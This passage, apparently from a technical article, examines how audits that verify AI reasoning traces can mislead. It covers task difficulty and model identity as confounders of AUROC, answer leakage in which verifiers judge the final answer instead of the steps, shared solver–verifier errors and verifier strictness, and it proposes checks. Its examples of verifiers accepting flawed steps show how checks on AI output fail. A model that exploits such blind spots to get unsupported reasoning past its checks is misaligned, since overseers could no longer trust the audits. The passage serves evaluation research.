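| The verifier can recognise the errors that the model makes | Fewer flawed traces pass | Pandit and colleagues: GPT-5 passed 10 of 158 flawed solutions, GPT-4.1 passed 126 |
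| Each claim needs one piece of evidence, and the trace cites only that | A bad citation is less likely to sit beside a good one | Jeong: 73% of well-evidenced answers with a bad citation also had a good one |

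## Separating the audit's signal from task difficulty

In a made-up example, a model makes 1,000 attempts, half at easy problems and half at hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones right. The audit passes 80% of the reasoning traces for easy problems and 20% of those for hard ones. Within each half, a trace is equally likely to pass whether its answer is right or wrong.

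| | Passed | Right among passed | Flagged | Right among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Hard problems | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All problems | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

The lift is 36 points overall but zero in each half. A pass means the problem is probably easy, but it doesn't indicate whether this attempt is better than another at the same problem. Difficulty is a confounder that affects both the verdict and whether the answer is correct, so the two are related even though neither depends on the other.

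The lift is still useful to someone who has the same mix of problems and no other information about their difficulty, because answers that pass are right 78% of the time. It would disappear if all the problems were easy, and it can't help choose between two attempts at the same problem. A score based only on whether a problem was easy would predict correctness better than the audit, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.69.

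Combining datasets of different difficulty causes the same problem. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data differs from the pattern in each group. The paper warns that a combined AUROC can reverse the ranking of two methods, so it averages the results from separate datasets.

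Real traces get worse as problems get harder, even when the answers are right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model on generated maths problems of increasing depth. The share of correct answers with invalid traces was 0.5% at depth 15, 7.5% at depth 20 and 31.6% at depth 23. Accuracy at those depths, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 99% to 83% and then 58%. A check of those traces would pass fewer on deeper problems, where the model is also wrong more often.

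Difficulty alone could explain why Karim and colleagues found that passed answers on reading comprehension were correct about 22 points more often than flagged ones. Suppose the model got the easier half of the questions right 88% of the time and the audit passed 38% of those traces, while the figures for the harder half were 45% and 4%. If verdicts were unrelated to correctness within each half, 84% of passed answers and 62% of flagged answers would be right overall. The published figures are almost the same, at 83.3% and 61.5%, although nothing shows that the questions divide this way.

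### Splitting a pooled score into two parts

Some of the correct–wrong pairs behind an AUROC come from the same problem and others from different problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses this to split a pooled AUROC, meaning one calculated from all the attempts together:

pooled AUROC = *λ* × within-problem AUROC + (1 − *λ*) × between-problem AUROC

Here *λ* is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, and it is usually tiny. Suppose the 1,000 attempts above were ten attempts at each of 100 problems, with nine right on every easy problem and three right on every hard one. Each easy problem then gives 9 same-problem pairs and each hard one gives 21, for a total of 1,500. There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs in all, so *λ* is about 0.6%. If the audit ranked all 1,500 same-problem pairs correctly instead of half of them, the pooled AUROC would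 rise by only 0.003.

In larger collections, an even smaller share of pairs compares two attempts by the same model at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly. More than 99.93% of its pairs compared different tasks or different models.

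With one attempt per problem, *λ* is zero because no two attempts share a problem, so the data contain no information about the within-problem part. A pooled AUROC of 0.95 could then come from an audit that detects good reasoning or from one that only passes more traces on easy problems.

Lift has a similar split, which follows from a standard rule for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

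lift = (*B* + *W*) / (*P*(1 − *P*))

*P* is the pass rate. *B* is the covariance, across problems, between each problem's accuracy and its pass rate, and *W* is the average covariance between verdict and correctness within a problem. In the opening example, one half of the problems is 0.30 above average on both accuracy and pass rate, and the other half is 0.30 below on both, so *B* is 0.09. Since *W* is zero and *P* is 0.50, the result is 0.09/0.25, or 36 points. Separating *B* from *W* again requires several attempts at each problem.

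A score based only on the problem gives every attempt at that problem the same value. Every comparison between a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem is therefore a tie, so the score's within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The leave-one-out pass rate, a common measure of difficulty, scores an attempt by the share of the *other* attempts at the same problem that were correct. ("Pass" here means a correct answer, not an audit verdict.) Suppose six of ten attempts are correct. For a correct attempt, five of the other nine are correct, so its score is 0.56. For a wrong attempt, six of the other nine are correct, so its score is 0.67. Every wrong attempt therefore scores higher than every correct one, and the within-problem AUROC is 0. This happens on every problem with both correct and wrong attempts, purely because the calculation omits the attempt's own result. An AUROC of 0.5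 still indicates no information.

### Predicting correctness without reading the trace

Several papers report that a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), can predict whether the model's answer will be right. Published AUROCs range from 0.79 to 0.95, and some probes use only the first four tokens of the response. Bulut tested how far task difficulty could explain this performance.

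The first test used 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. Bulut scored each answer by its leave-one-out pass rate, which is the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. This score uses neither the trace nor the text of the problem. For 92% of the problems, it came from only one other attempt, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.873 across the dataset, well inside the range that the probe papers report. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by Llama 3.3 70B, the same method reached 0.917.

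In the second test, Bulut closely reconstructed a published probe, using a public collection of 128 maths problems with 256 attempts each by a small version of DeepSeek-R1. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original paper. Bulut then tested the same probe on all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems whose outcomes varied enough for a within-problem comparison.

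| Tokens written so far | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The 95% interval for the within-problem figure at four tokens is 0.466 to 0.527, which includes 0.5. The pooled result therefore came almost entirely from differences between problems. It also faded quickly, which suggests that later text replaced information about the question that the activations contained at first.

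There was still a small signal within problems. When Bulut trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average activations, its AUROC was 0.556 at 32 tokens and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem showed that the signal at four tokens was concentrated in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. These three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers. In two of them, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than the correct ones because the model had sometimes answered without reasoning first.

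These results are limited because the probe test covered only one small model, mathematics, and the first 512 tokens. Bulut also had to recompute the activations with a compressed copy of the model, whose top prediction matched the recorded token about 91% of the time. An audit covers the whole trace, so it has far more evidence than the probe had.

Some evidence suggests that later text is more informative about correctness. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, took four measures of how strongly a model favours particular next tokens and averaged each over complete responses from five models. In all 20 combinations of measure and model, the measure was better at identifying questions that the model usually got right than at picking out the correct responses to one question. Information about difficulty appeared early, while the weaker information about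 correctness was concentrated near the end. For four of the five models, the tokens of the final answer gave the best within-question AUROC.

The same weakness appears in programming. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found that predictors of whether a program works carried over from one benchmark to another largely because they identified problems the model tended to fail. The predictors had limited ability to rank different programs for the same problem.

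### Model ability as a second confounder

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty, but model ability can still confound the comparison if the attempts come from different models. A stronger model may write tidier traces and also get more answers right. The audit's verdict could then indicate which model wrote the trace without indicating whether that attempt succeeded.

The *VeriCoT* results on logic puzzles show how large this effect could be. The system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher pass rate and higher accuracy than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Pooling equal numbers of traces from the two systems would produce a lift of about 7 points, even if verdicts had no relation to correctness within either system.

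Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, measured both confounders in coding agents, which edit software and run tests to fix reported issues. They used 3,492 runs by seven models on 500 issues, with one run per model on each issue. Their predictors used a run's text to estimate whether it would fail. The main comparison covered the 2,840 runs still in progress after 20 steps.

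Shi and Assunção compared the predictors with two scores that don't use the run itself. The first was the issue's difficulty, measured by how many of 16 other models failed it, and the second was the model's overall failure rate on other issues. They also split same-issue pairs by whether the weaker or the stronger model produced the failed run.

| AUROC | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
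|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model identity | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Predictor using the full run so far | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Difficulty alone did far better than the predictor over all pairs. On same-issue pairs, model identity alone reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with the predictor's 0.61, so the predictor's score may not reflect anything about the run itself. The last two columns suggest that the predictor was largely ranking the models, although it was not given the identity of the model that produced each run. A predictor that detected failing runs should score above 0.5 in both columns, but this one scored below 0.5 when the stronger model failed.

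When Shi and Assunção added the predictor's score to difficulty and model identity, the pooled AUROC changed by −0.001, with a 90% interval of −0.003 to 0.000. They had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.02 of zero as negligible, and all 18 versions of the predictor met that standard. There was also no gain in a more direct test on same-issue pairs, where AUROC changed by −0.011, with a 95% interval of −0.024 to 0.002.

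Most of these predictors relied on word frequencies, and the rest used a very small language model, so a better predictor might find more signal in the runs. In a separate set of repeated runs by two Llama models, difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes. Another 42% came from differences between runs of the same model on the same issue, which left plenty for a good predictor to detect.

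Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. In 67,074 runs by one Qwen model, their predictor's within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth, while its pooled AUROC was about 0.66 or 0.67. In 80,036 runs by three Llama models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. The 0.65 figure covers only runs that lasted twenty turns, but it is another sign that evidence about a particular attempt can build up as it proceeds.

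### Trace length

Even one model's attempts at the same problem can differ in length. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models. For most of the models, shorter traces for the same question reached the right answer more often, in both mathematics and science.

An audit that requires every step to pass is more likely to flag a long trace by mistake. Suppose correct traces for a problem have 8 steps, wrong ones have 14, and the verifier flags 5% of steps at random. Then 66% of the correct traces pass and 49% of the wrong ones do. The within-problem AUROC is 0.59, and if half the answers are right, the lift is 18 points, even though the flags are unrelated to whether the steps are supported. In this example, the number of steps alone would predict correctness perfectly.

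Whether longer runs are more likely to fail can depend on which runs are compared. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding-agent runs, in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. When different agents were compared on the same task, successful runs were often longer. An analysis that pools several models therefore has to account for model identity and length together.

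Adjusting for length can also remove some of the audit's real signal, because an unsupported step that sends the model down a wrong path may make the trace longer. It is therefore best to report the result both with and without the adjustment. If a large within-problem relation disappears after adjustment, the audit may still be useful for prediction, but counting steps would give the same information with less effort.

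### Signals that remain within a problem

Some scores distinguish correct from wrong attempts at the same problem. In the clearest example, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025, *Hybrid Reinforcement*) tested a reward model, a model trained to score responses, on groups of attempts at the same maths problem. A program labelled each attempt correct or wrong by comparing its final answer with the answer key.

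The reward model's average AUROC within these groups was 0.79, and the median was 0.92. It was at least 0.9 in 57% of groups and between 0.4 and 0.6 in 14%. Some of this spread is probably noise, because the training runs used only 8 or 16 attempts per problem. A group of eight attempts with one wrong answer has only seven pairs of right and wrong answers from which to calculate the AUROC.

Difficulty can't explain an average AUROC of 0.79 within groups, so the reward model must have detected differences between attempts. Those differences may not be in the reasoning, because the model's developers trained it on whether final answers were right, and it scores the whole response, including the final answer. It may recognise a correct answer, or work out enough of the problem to reject a wrong one. It may give low scores to responses that stop before reaching an answer or state it in an unusual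 format, which the answer-checking program would often mark as wrong. It may also detect unsupported steps, but the AUROC alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Feng and colleagues found a signal closer to the reasoning. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph and mark the approaches that the model had abandoned. Among traces for the same question, those with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong, for all ten models and in both subjects. When they chose the trace with the smallest share from 64 attempts, accuracy on 30 competition problems was roughly 5% to 13% higher than with a random choice. An abandoned step can be well supported, so this is not a test of support, but it does show that the written trace can contain information about whether a particular attempt succeeded.

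### The missing test of a support audit

These studies tested probes, measures of certainty, predictors of agent failure, reward models or the structure of traces, and none tested a support audit. Their results show that difficulty can produce a high pooled score, but not how much of any audit's lift comes from difficulty.

No published study appears to report a support audit's within-problem AUROC over many attempts at each problem. The closest is Yue and Qu's geometry audit, which compared one correct and one wrong trace per problem. The correct trace did better in the audit on 16 problems, the wrong trace did better on 2, and the rest were ties. If the audit couldn't distinguish correct traces from wrong ones, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.1% of the time. Differences in difficulty can't explain the split either, because both traces in each pair came from the same problem.

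The audit therefore seems to have detected something real about individual attempts, but only on a small share of the problems. It might do better on ordinary wrong traces, because the ones tested were deliberately hard cases.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) sampled suitable traces, four for each of 500 problems, but used them for a different purpose. It checked whether the steps followed logically only in the 1,768 traces with correct answers, so its results include no wrong attempts for comparison.

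Ling and colleagues generated ten traces per problem and checked all of them for support. But they reported only how discarding the failed traces changed the accuracy of a majority vote, which doesn't show how well the verdicts separated correct traces from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues show why with an example of five responses to one question, where four give the same wrong answer and one is right. If the correct response scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1, the ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer still wins a weighted vote by 4 to 2.

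### Running a within-problem comparison

In the simplest design, one model attempts each problem several times under the same settings, and the audit checks each trace separately. Only problems with both correct and wrong answers are informative, so the number of attempts matters. If the model solves a problem with probability *q*, the chance that *r* attempts include both outcomes is 1 − *q*^*r* − (1 − *q*)^*r*.

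| Model's chance of solving the problem | Mixed outcomes in 4 attempts | In 8 attempts | In 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 98% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

Testing a strong model therefore requires either harder problems or many more attempts. The result will apply to problems that the model gets right only some of the time, which may be a small part of its ordinary work.

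For pass-or-flag verdicts, the earlier formula, ½ + (*s* − *f*)/2, gives the within-problem AUROC when applied to each problem separately. If a problem has six correct traces, five of which pass, and two wrong traces, one of which passes, its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.83 − 0.50)/2, or 0.67. If the audit gives a numerical score, it is better to use that than the verdict, because two traces that both pass would otherwise tie.

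Studies average over problems in different ways. Zhou and colleagues weight every problem equally, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each problem by its number of pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. Sixteen attempts give 64 pairs if half are right but only 15 if all but one are, so weighting by pairs favours problems of medium difficulty. The choice can change the result a little. Bulut's probe scored 0.496 when problems with more failures counted more and 0.515 when problems were weighted by pairs.

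It helps to report both the pooled and the within-problem AUROC. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026), which tests scores from judge models, reports both and uses the difference to estimate the contribution of task difficulty.

**Adjust for length and model.** Conditional logistic regression can do this while holding the problem fixed. It starts from an equation for the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that an attempt is correct:

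log-odds of a correct answer = *α* + *β* × pass + *γ* × length + *δ*

Each problem has its own *α* for its difficulty, and each model has its own *δ*. *Pass* is 1 for a passed trace and 0 for a flagged one. The method takes the number of correct attempts at each problem as given and models which attempts were correct. All attempts at a problem share the same *α*, so it cancels out and the method doesn't estimate it.

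To interpret *β*, suppose a problem has one correct and one wrong attempt, both by the same model and of the same length, and the audit passes one and flags the other. The probability that the passed attempt is the correct one is *e*^*β*/(1 + *e*^*β*), which is 50% if *β* is zero and 75% if *e*^*β* is 3. The *δ* term drops out if the data include only one model. Running the analysis separately for each model is also worthwhile when there are several, since the same verdict may be more informative for some than for others.

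A question-only baseline predicts whether an answer is correct from information available before the model starts, such as the topic, a difficulty rating and the length of the question. To look for a signal beyond difficulty, researchers can add the audit's verdict to this baseline and check whether predictions improve on problems that were not used for fitting. This is the main method when there is only one attempt per problem.

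Bulut ran such a test on two small models. The baseline used a human difficulty rating, the topic, five counts from the problem's text and which model was used. Its AUROC on new problems was 0.83, and adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of each attempt raised this to 0.85. The test had only 33 runs, so the interval for the gain was wide, from −0.054 to 0.167. The result doesn't establish a gain or rule out a useful one.

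A weak baseline makes the audit look better than it is, because the audit's score may partly reflect task difficulty that the baseline misses. In two collections of coding tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got AUROCs of only about 0.60 and 0.62 from the issue text and project name. Using the results of other runs at the same task gave 0.95 and 0.97, which shows that the text and project name missed most of what made the tasks hard.

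Agreement among a few extra answers is another possible measure of difficulty. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) used agreement among three answers in a study of 300 grade-school maths problems. After adjustment for agreement and length, traces in which the model's uncertainty changed steadily in one direction had 2.4 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0). This is encouraging, but the agreement measure can take only three values, so the adjustment probably missed some differences in difficulty.

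A difficulty measure based on other attempts should use attempts from a separate batch or from other models, as in Shi and Assunção's study. In a within-problem regression, a leave-one-out pass rate would reveal which attempts are correct, because it is always higher for a problem's wrong attempts than for its correct ones.

As with a corrected pass rate, the uncertainty interval should come from resampling whole problems, not single attempts. Shuffling the right and wrong labels among the attempts at each problem can test whether the audit has any within-problem signal. This keeps each problem's accuracy the same but breaks any link between verdict and correctness within the problem. If the real AUROC is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

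**Report how many problems had mixed outcomes.** This number says more about the strength of the test than the total number of attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for how much the within-problem AUROC varies by chance when a score has no signal and no ties:

*σ* = √(Σ *RW*(*R* + *W* + 1)/12) / Σ *RW*

*R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong attempts at a problem, and the sums cover all the mixed problems. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.8*σ*.

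| Mixed problems, with 8 attempts each | Detectable AUROC if 4 are right and 4 wrong | If 7 are right and 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Pass-or-flag verdicts produce many ties, so the shuffling test estimates their chance variation better than the table does, but the table still shows its rough size. If a numerical audit score had a within-problem AUROC of 0.5 on 25 mixed problems, the true value could still be close to 0.6, and distinguishing the two would take several times as many problems.

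## Checking that the verifier judges the steps and not the answer

A within-problem comparison can show that an audit detects something about individual attempts, but the audit may be detecting only the final answer. A verifier that can solve the problem could separate correct from wrong attempts without judging any of the steps, by passing every trace whose answer matches its own and flagging the rest.

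Suppose a model misreads 1954 as 1945 in the bridge history and answers "16 years". A verifier that works out the correct answer, 25, will flag the trace because the answers differ. The flag is right, but it doesn't show that the fault is in step 2. If another trace cites the wrong passage and still reaches 25, the same verifier will pass it. This problem is called answer leakage, because the final answer affects verdicts that should depend only on the steps and their evidence.

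### Predicting correctness without reading the steps

Suppose the solver, the model that writes the traces, gets 70% of a set of four-option questions right, and the verifier ignores the traces. Instead, the verifier answers each question itself and passes a trace if the two answers match. If the two models' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the lift depends on how many questions the verifier answers correctly.

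| Questions the verifier gets right | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Precision | Accuracy among flagged traces | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3% | 98% | 19% | 79 points |
| 60% | 60% | 13% | 91% | 52% | 39 points |
| 30% | 30% | 23% | 75% | 68% | 7 points |

The lift in the first row is more than twice the 36 points that Karim and colleagues found on lookup tasks. Such a verifier would help people decide which answers to trust. But they couldn't use its flags to find the step to repair, and it does worst on questions it can't answer itself, where people may need an audit most.

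A verifier's ratings may also depend on how a trace states its answer. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated individual steps and rated late ones too low. The bias was largest, at 43.9 percentage points, for restatements in the last fifth of a trace, which often summarise the final answer. An audit that requires every step to pass could therefore flag a sound trace because it ends with a summary.

### Verifiers that solve the problem again

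Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judge one another's solutions. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the average success rate across models measured the problem's difficulty. The verifiers judged up to eight of each model's solutions per problem, with half of them correct where possible. They saw each full solution but no answer key, and gave one verdict on the whole solution rather than on each step.

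Verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions they rejected, although two models that reasoned at length before each verdict caught more wrong solutions on easier problems. The rejection rate for wrong solutions depended more on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

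A verifier sometimes rejects a correct solution because it gets the problem wrong itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. This figure is rough because it relies on one model's judgment and includes partial solutions. The other 61% or so of the false rejections had other causes.

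In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob returns either of the two balls of the colour Alice moved, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o accepted the count of six possible outcomes and two favourable ones, but rejected 1/3 because its own answer was 1/5.

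A verifier that only checks whether an answer matches its own can do worse than guessing. If it always picks a wrong option on three-option questions, it never passes a correct answer but passes about half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options. Its AUROC is then 0.5 + (0 − 0.5)/2, or 0.25. Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that this kind of matching explains why verifiers did worse than chance on hard verbal reasoning problems.

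A verifier may not need to solve a problem to check a solution. When Pandit and colleagues had three frontier models check their own olympiad solutions, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. To get this result, however, a model only has to do better than accepting every step, which would agree with the human labels on exactly the share of steps that were correct.

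*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of answer leakage. The researchers planted faults in maths solutions but kept the right answers. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary step or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the fault.

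All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems. When a flawed solution had a right answer, the best grader, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4% of the planted faults, while GPT-5 detected 51.6% and o1 25.2%. When the answer was also wrong, every model marked the solution down at least 97.4% of the time. The difference between the two cases was much smaller for people. On an easier set of problems, they marked down 74.5% of flawed solutions with right answers and 80.3% of those with wrong answers.

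In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution contains an assertion that a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" makes the number of trucks 20, and a remark that 20 trucks plus twice as many cars makes 60 vehicles. The remark confirms the answer but doesn't derive it, yet GPT-6 Astra treated it as a derivation and gave the solution full marks.

The two kinds of flawed solution contained different faults, which confounds the comparison between them. People also did little better than chance at noticing deleted steps, which suggests that some graders tolerate gaps. But Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the answer directly in four open models. When they replaced the internal activations from a right answer with those from a wrong one, a substantial share of verdicts changed.

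### Replacing or removing the final answer

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that don't require access to the verifier's activations. The first keeps the reasoning in every trace but replaces the final answer with the correct one, in a standard format. The second deletes lines that announce the answer, such as "Final Answer: 25". Each trace keeps its original label, so one that originally gave a wrong answer still counts as wrong. The effect on the AUROC within a problem depends on whether the verifier was using the steps or the answer.

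| Basis for the verdict | After replacing the answer | After removing the answer lines |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the steps | Still well above 0.5 | Still well above 0.5 |
| A match with the verifier's own answer | About 0.5, because all attempts now have the same answer | Still above 0.5 if the answer also appears in the working |
| How the trace states its answer | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

Removing the final answer is the weaker test for a verifier that solves the problem again. If we delete the final "25 years" from the bridge trace, the same figure still appears in step 4, where the verifier can compare it with its own answer.

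Zollicoffer and colleagues applied both tests to eight scoring methods, using traces from five models on four benchmarks. The methods score a question by comparing ten traces, and none checks whether the steps are supported. The table shows four of the results.

| Method | Benchmark and model | AUROC, answer replaced | AUROC, answer lines removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Object tracking, Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.55 |
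| RACE | Graduate-level science, Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| NSN | Competition maths, Nemotron 30B | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| TRACT | Object tracking, Gemma 3 27B | 0.77 | 0.77 |

RACE combines several signals, including agreement between traces and the fit between reasoning and answer. Its results changed a lot even though the reasoning stayed the same, so they probably depended on the answers. At 0.24, it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. NSN measures how much the responses agree in meaning. It scored exactly 0.50 in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark when every response had the same answer.

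TRACT, the researchers' own method, uses features such as hedging words, step lengths and shared vocabulary. Its results were stable largely because it discards answer lines before scoring. It doesn't check whether any step follows from another, so passing both tests doesn't prove that a method judges whether steps are supported. Zollicoffer and colleagues make the same point about their tests. TRACT also gives each question a single score, so it could do well just by recognising hard questions.

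The modified traces need to be compared with the originals as well as with each other. On maths traces from GPT-OSS-120B, TRACT scored 0.81 before modification, 0.70 after removal and 0.69 after replacement. Comparing only the last two scores would make TRACT look stable and miss the drop from 0.81.

Replacing the final answer can also change the verdict when an audit treats that answer as a step. If a trace's steps lead to 16 but its answer is changed to 25, the last step becomes unsupported and the verifier should flag it. It's therefore better to compare the verdicts on the earlier steps. The comparison should also leave out traces whose only fault was the final answer, like the accurate count of r's that ended in the wrong total, because replacing the answer corrects them.

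### Mistakes that the solver and verifier share

Hiding the answer doesn't help when the verifier makes the same mistake as the solver. If both models misread a passage in the same way, the verifier will accept the faulty step even if it checks that step carefully.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. In their main comparison, 21 models each solved problems and judged solutions from themselves, their model family and other families. They measured "verifier gain", the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. By the earlier identity, this equals lift multiplied by the share of traces the verifier flags.

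Models gained least from verifying their own solutions and most from verifying solutions from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. In a smaller test with 12 models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

Some of the low gain from self-checking may have a harmless explanation. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions respectively, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families, so a second check by the same model may have had fewer errors left to find. The family labels are also rough, because the DeepSeek models in the study were Qwen models with further training. A verifier from "another family" was therefore sometimes closely related to the model it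 checked.

A different family doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 25% and *ρ* is 0.36, the share that both accept is 13.0%. Choosing a second model from another family might reduce *ρ* to 0.26 and the share that both accept to 11.1%. But if the new model accepts 30% of false claims, that share is 12.7%, and most of the reduction is lost.

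Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations by averaging within and across families, using classifiers that read the models' activations. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so changing family did not help. The models judged fixed claims that none of them had written, so the test leaves out any preference for familiar reasoning. That may be why Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit.

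*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more closely correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Even a different type of judge may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

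### Strictness

A verifier's strictness is its general tendency to reject steps. Changing it can change the pass rate even if the traces stay the same. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, two sets of instructions for checking the solutions in ProcessBench. The model accepted 78.8% of the fully correct solutions to one set of olympiad problems with the standard instructions, but 49.6% with instructions to be more critical. The share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error rose only from 7.7% to 13.3%.

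Changing only the instructions therefore lowered the pass rate on those fully correct solutions by 29 points. The same change shifted the pass rate of the larger Qwen3-8B by less than 2 points, so the effect depends on the verifier. Pass rates can be compared over time only if the verifier, its instructions and the pass mark stay the same.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues also changed strictness by adjusting Qwen3-8B's activations at the paragraph break before it discussed each step. On competition maths, the most effective strict setting reduced the number of flawed solutions the model accepted by 33.3%, and the most effective lenient setting reduced false rejections by 56.5%. Each adjustment tended to increase the opposite kind of mistake when applied to every solution.

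These results suggest that the verifier already favours a verdict before it writes about the step. In one case, it accepted the claim that (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 equals *x* + 44 and repeated the faulty working. After the strict adjustment, it recalculated and got *x* + 59. A verifier's written explanation is therefore weak evidence that it checked the step.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues then built a method that predicts whether the whole solution is correct and adjusts how strictly it judges the steps accordingly. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3 out of 100. However, the verdict on each step depends partly on that prediction, which gives the final answer another way to influence an audit.

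### Checks to run

These checks work best on problems that have both correct and wrong attempts. Running the unchanged audit twice before the other checks shows how often verdicts change by chance.

| Check | What to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the answer | Remove the final answer and show the verifier each step with only the evidence it cites | The gap between the true-pass and false-pass rates mostly disappears |
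| Swap answers | Exchange the final answers of a correct and a wrong attempt at the same problem | Verdicts on earlier steps change more often than between two ordinary runs, especially if faulty steps pass once the answer is right |
| Plant unsupported steps | Add the same kinds of fault to traces with right and wrong answers | The verifier flags planted steps little more often than untouched ones, or misses more of them when the answer is right |
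| Change the verifier's family | Have verifiers from two families check solvers from both | Each verifier is more lenient than the other towards wrong attempts from its own family |
| Remove the trace | Show the same verifier only the question and the answer | The full audit has no higher within-problem AUROC than this answer-only check |

*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for physics calculations, shows one way to hide the answer. Its step verifier receives only the entry under review and the entries on which that entry relies. Hiding the answer can also change how strict the verifier is. If the true-pass and false-pass rates both fall by 15 points, the verifier has become stricter, but the gap between the rates is unchanged, so there is no sign of leakage.

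Planted faults should include changes that leave every claim true, such as citing passage D instead of passage B for the council vote. The verifier should also flag the step that contains the planted fault. With 100 planted faults, a catch rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%, so a small difference between verifiers is weak evidence that one is better.

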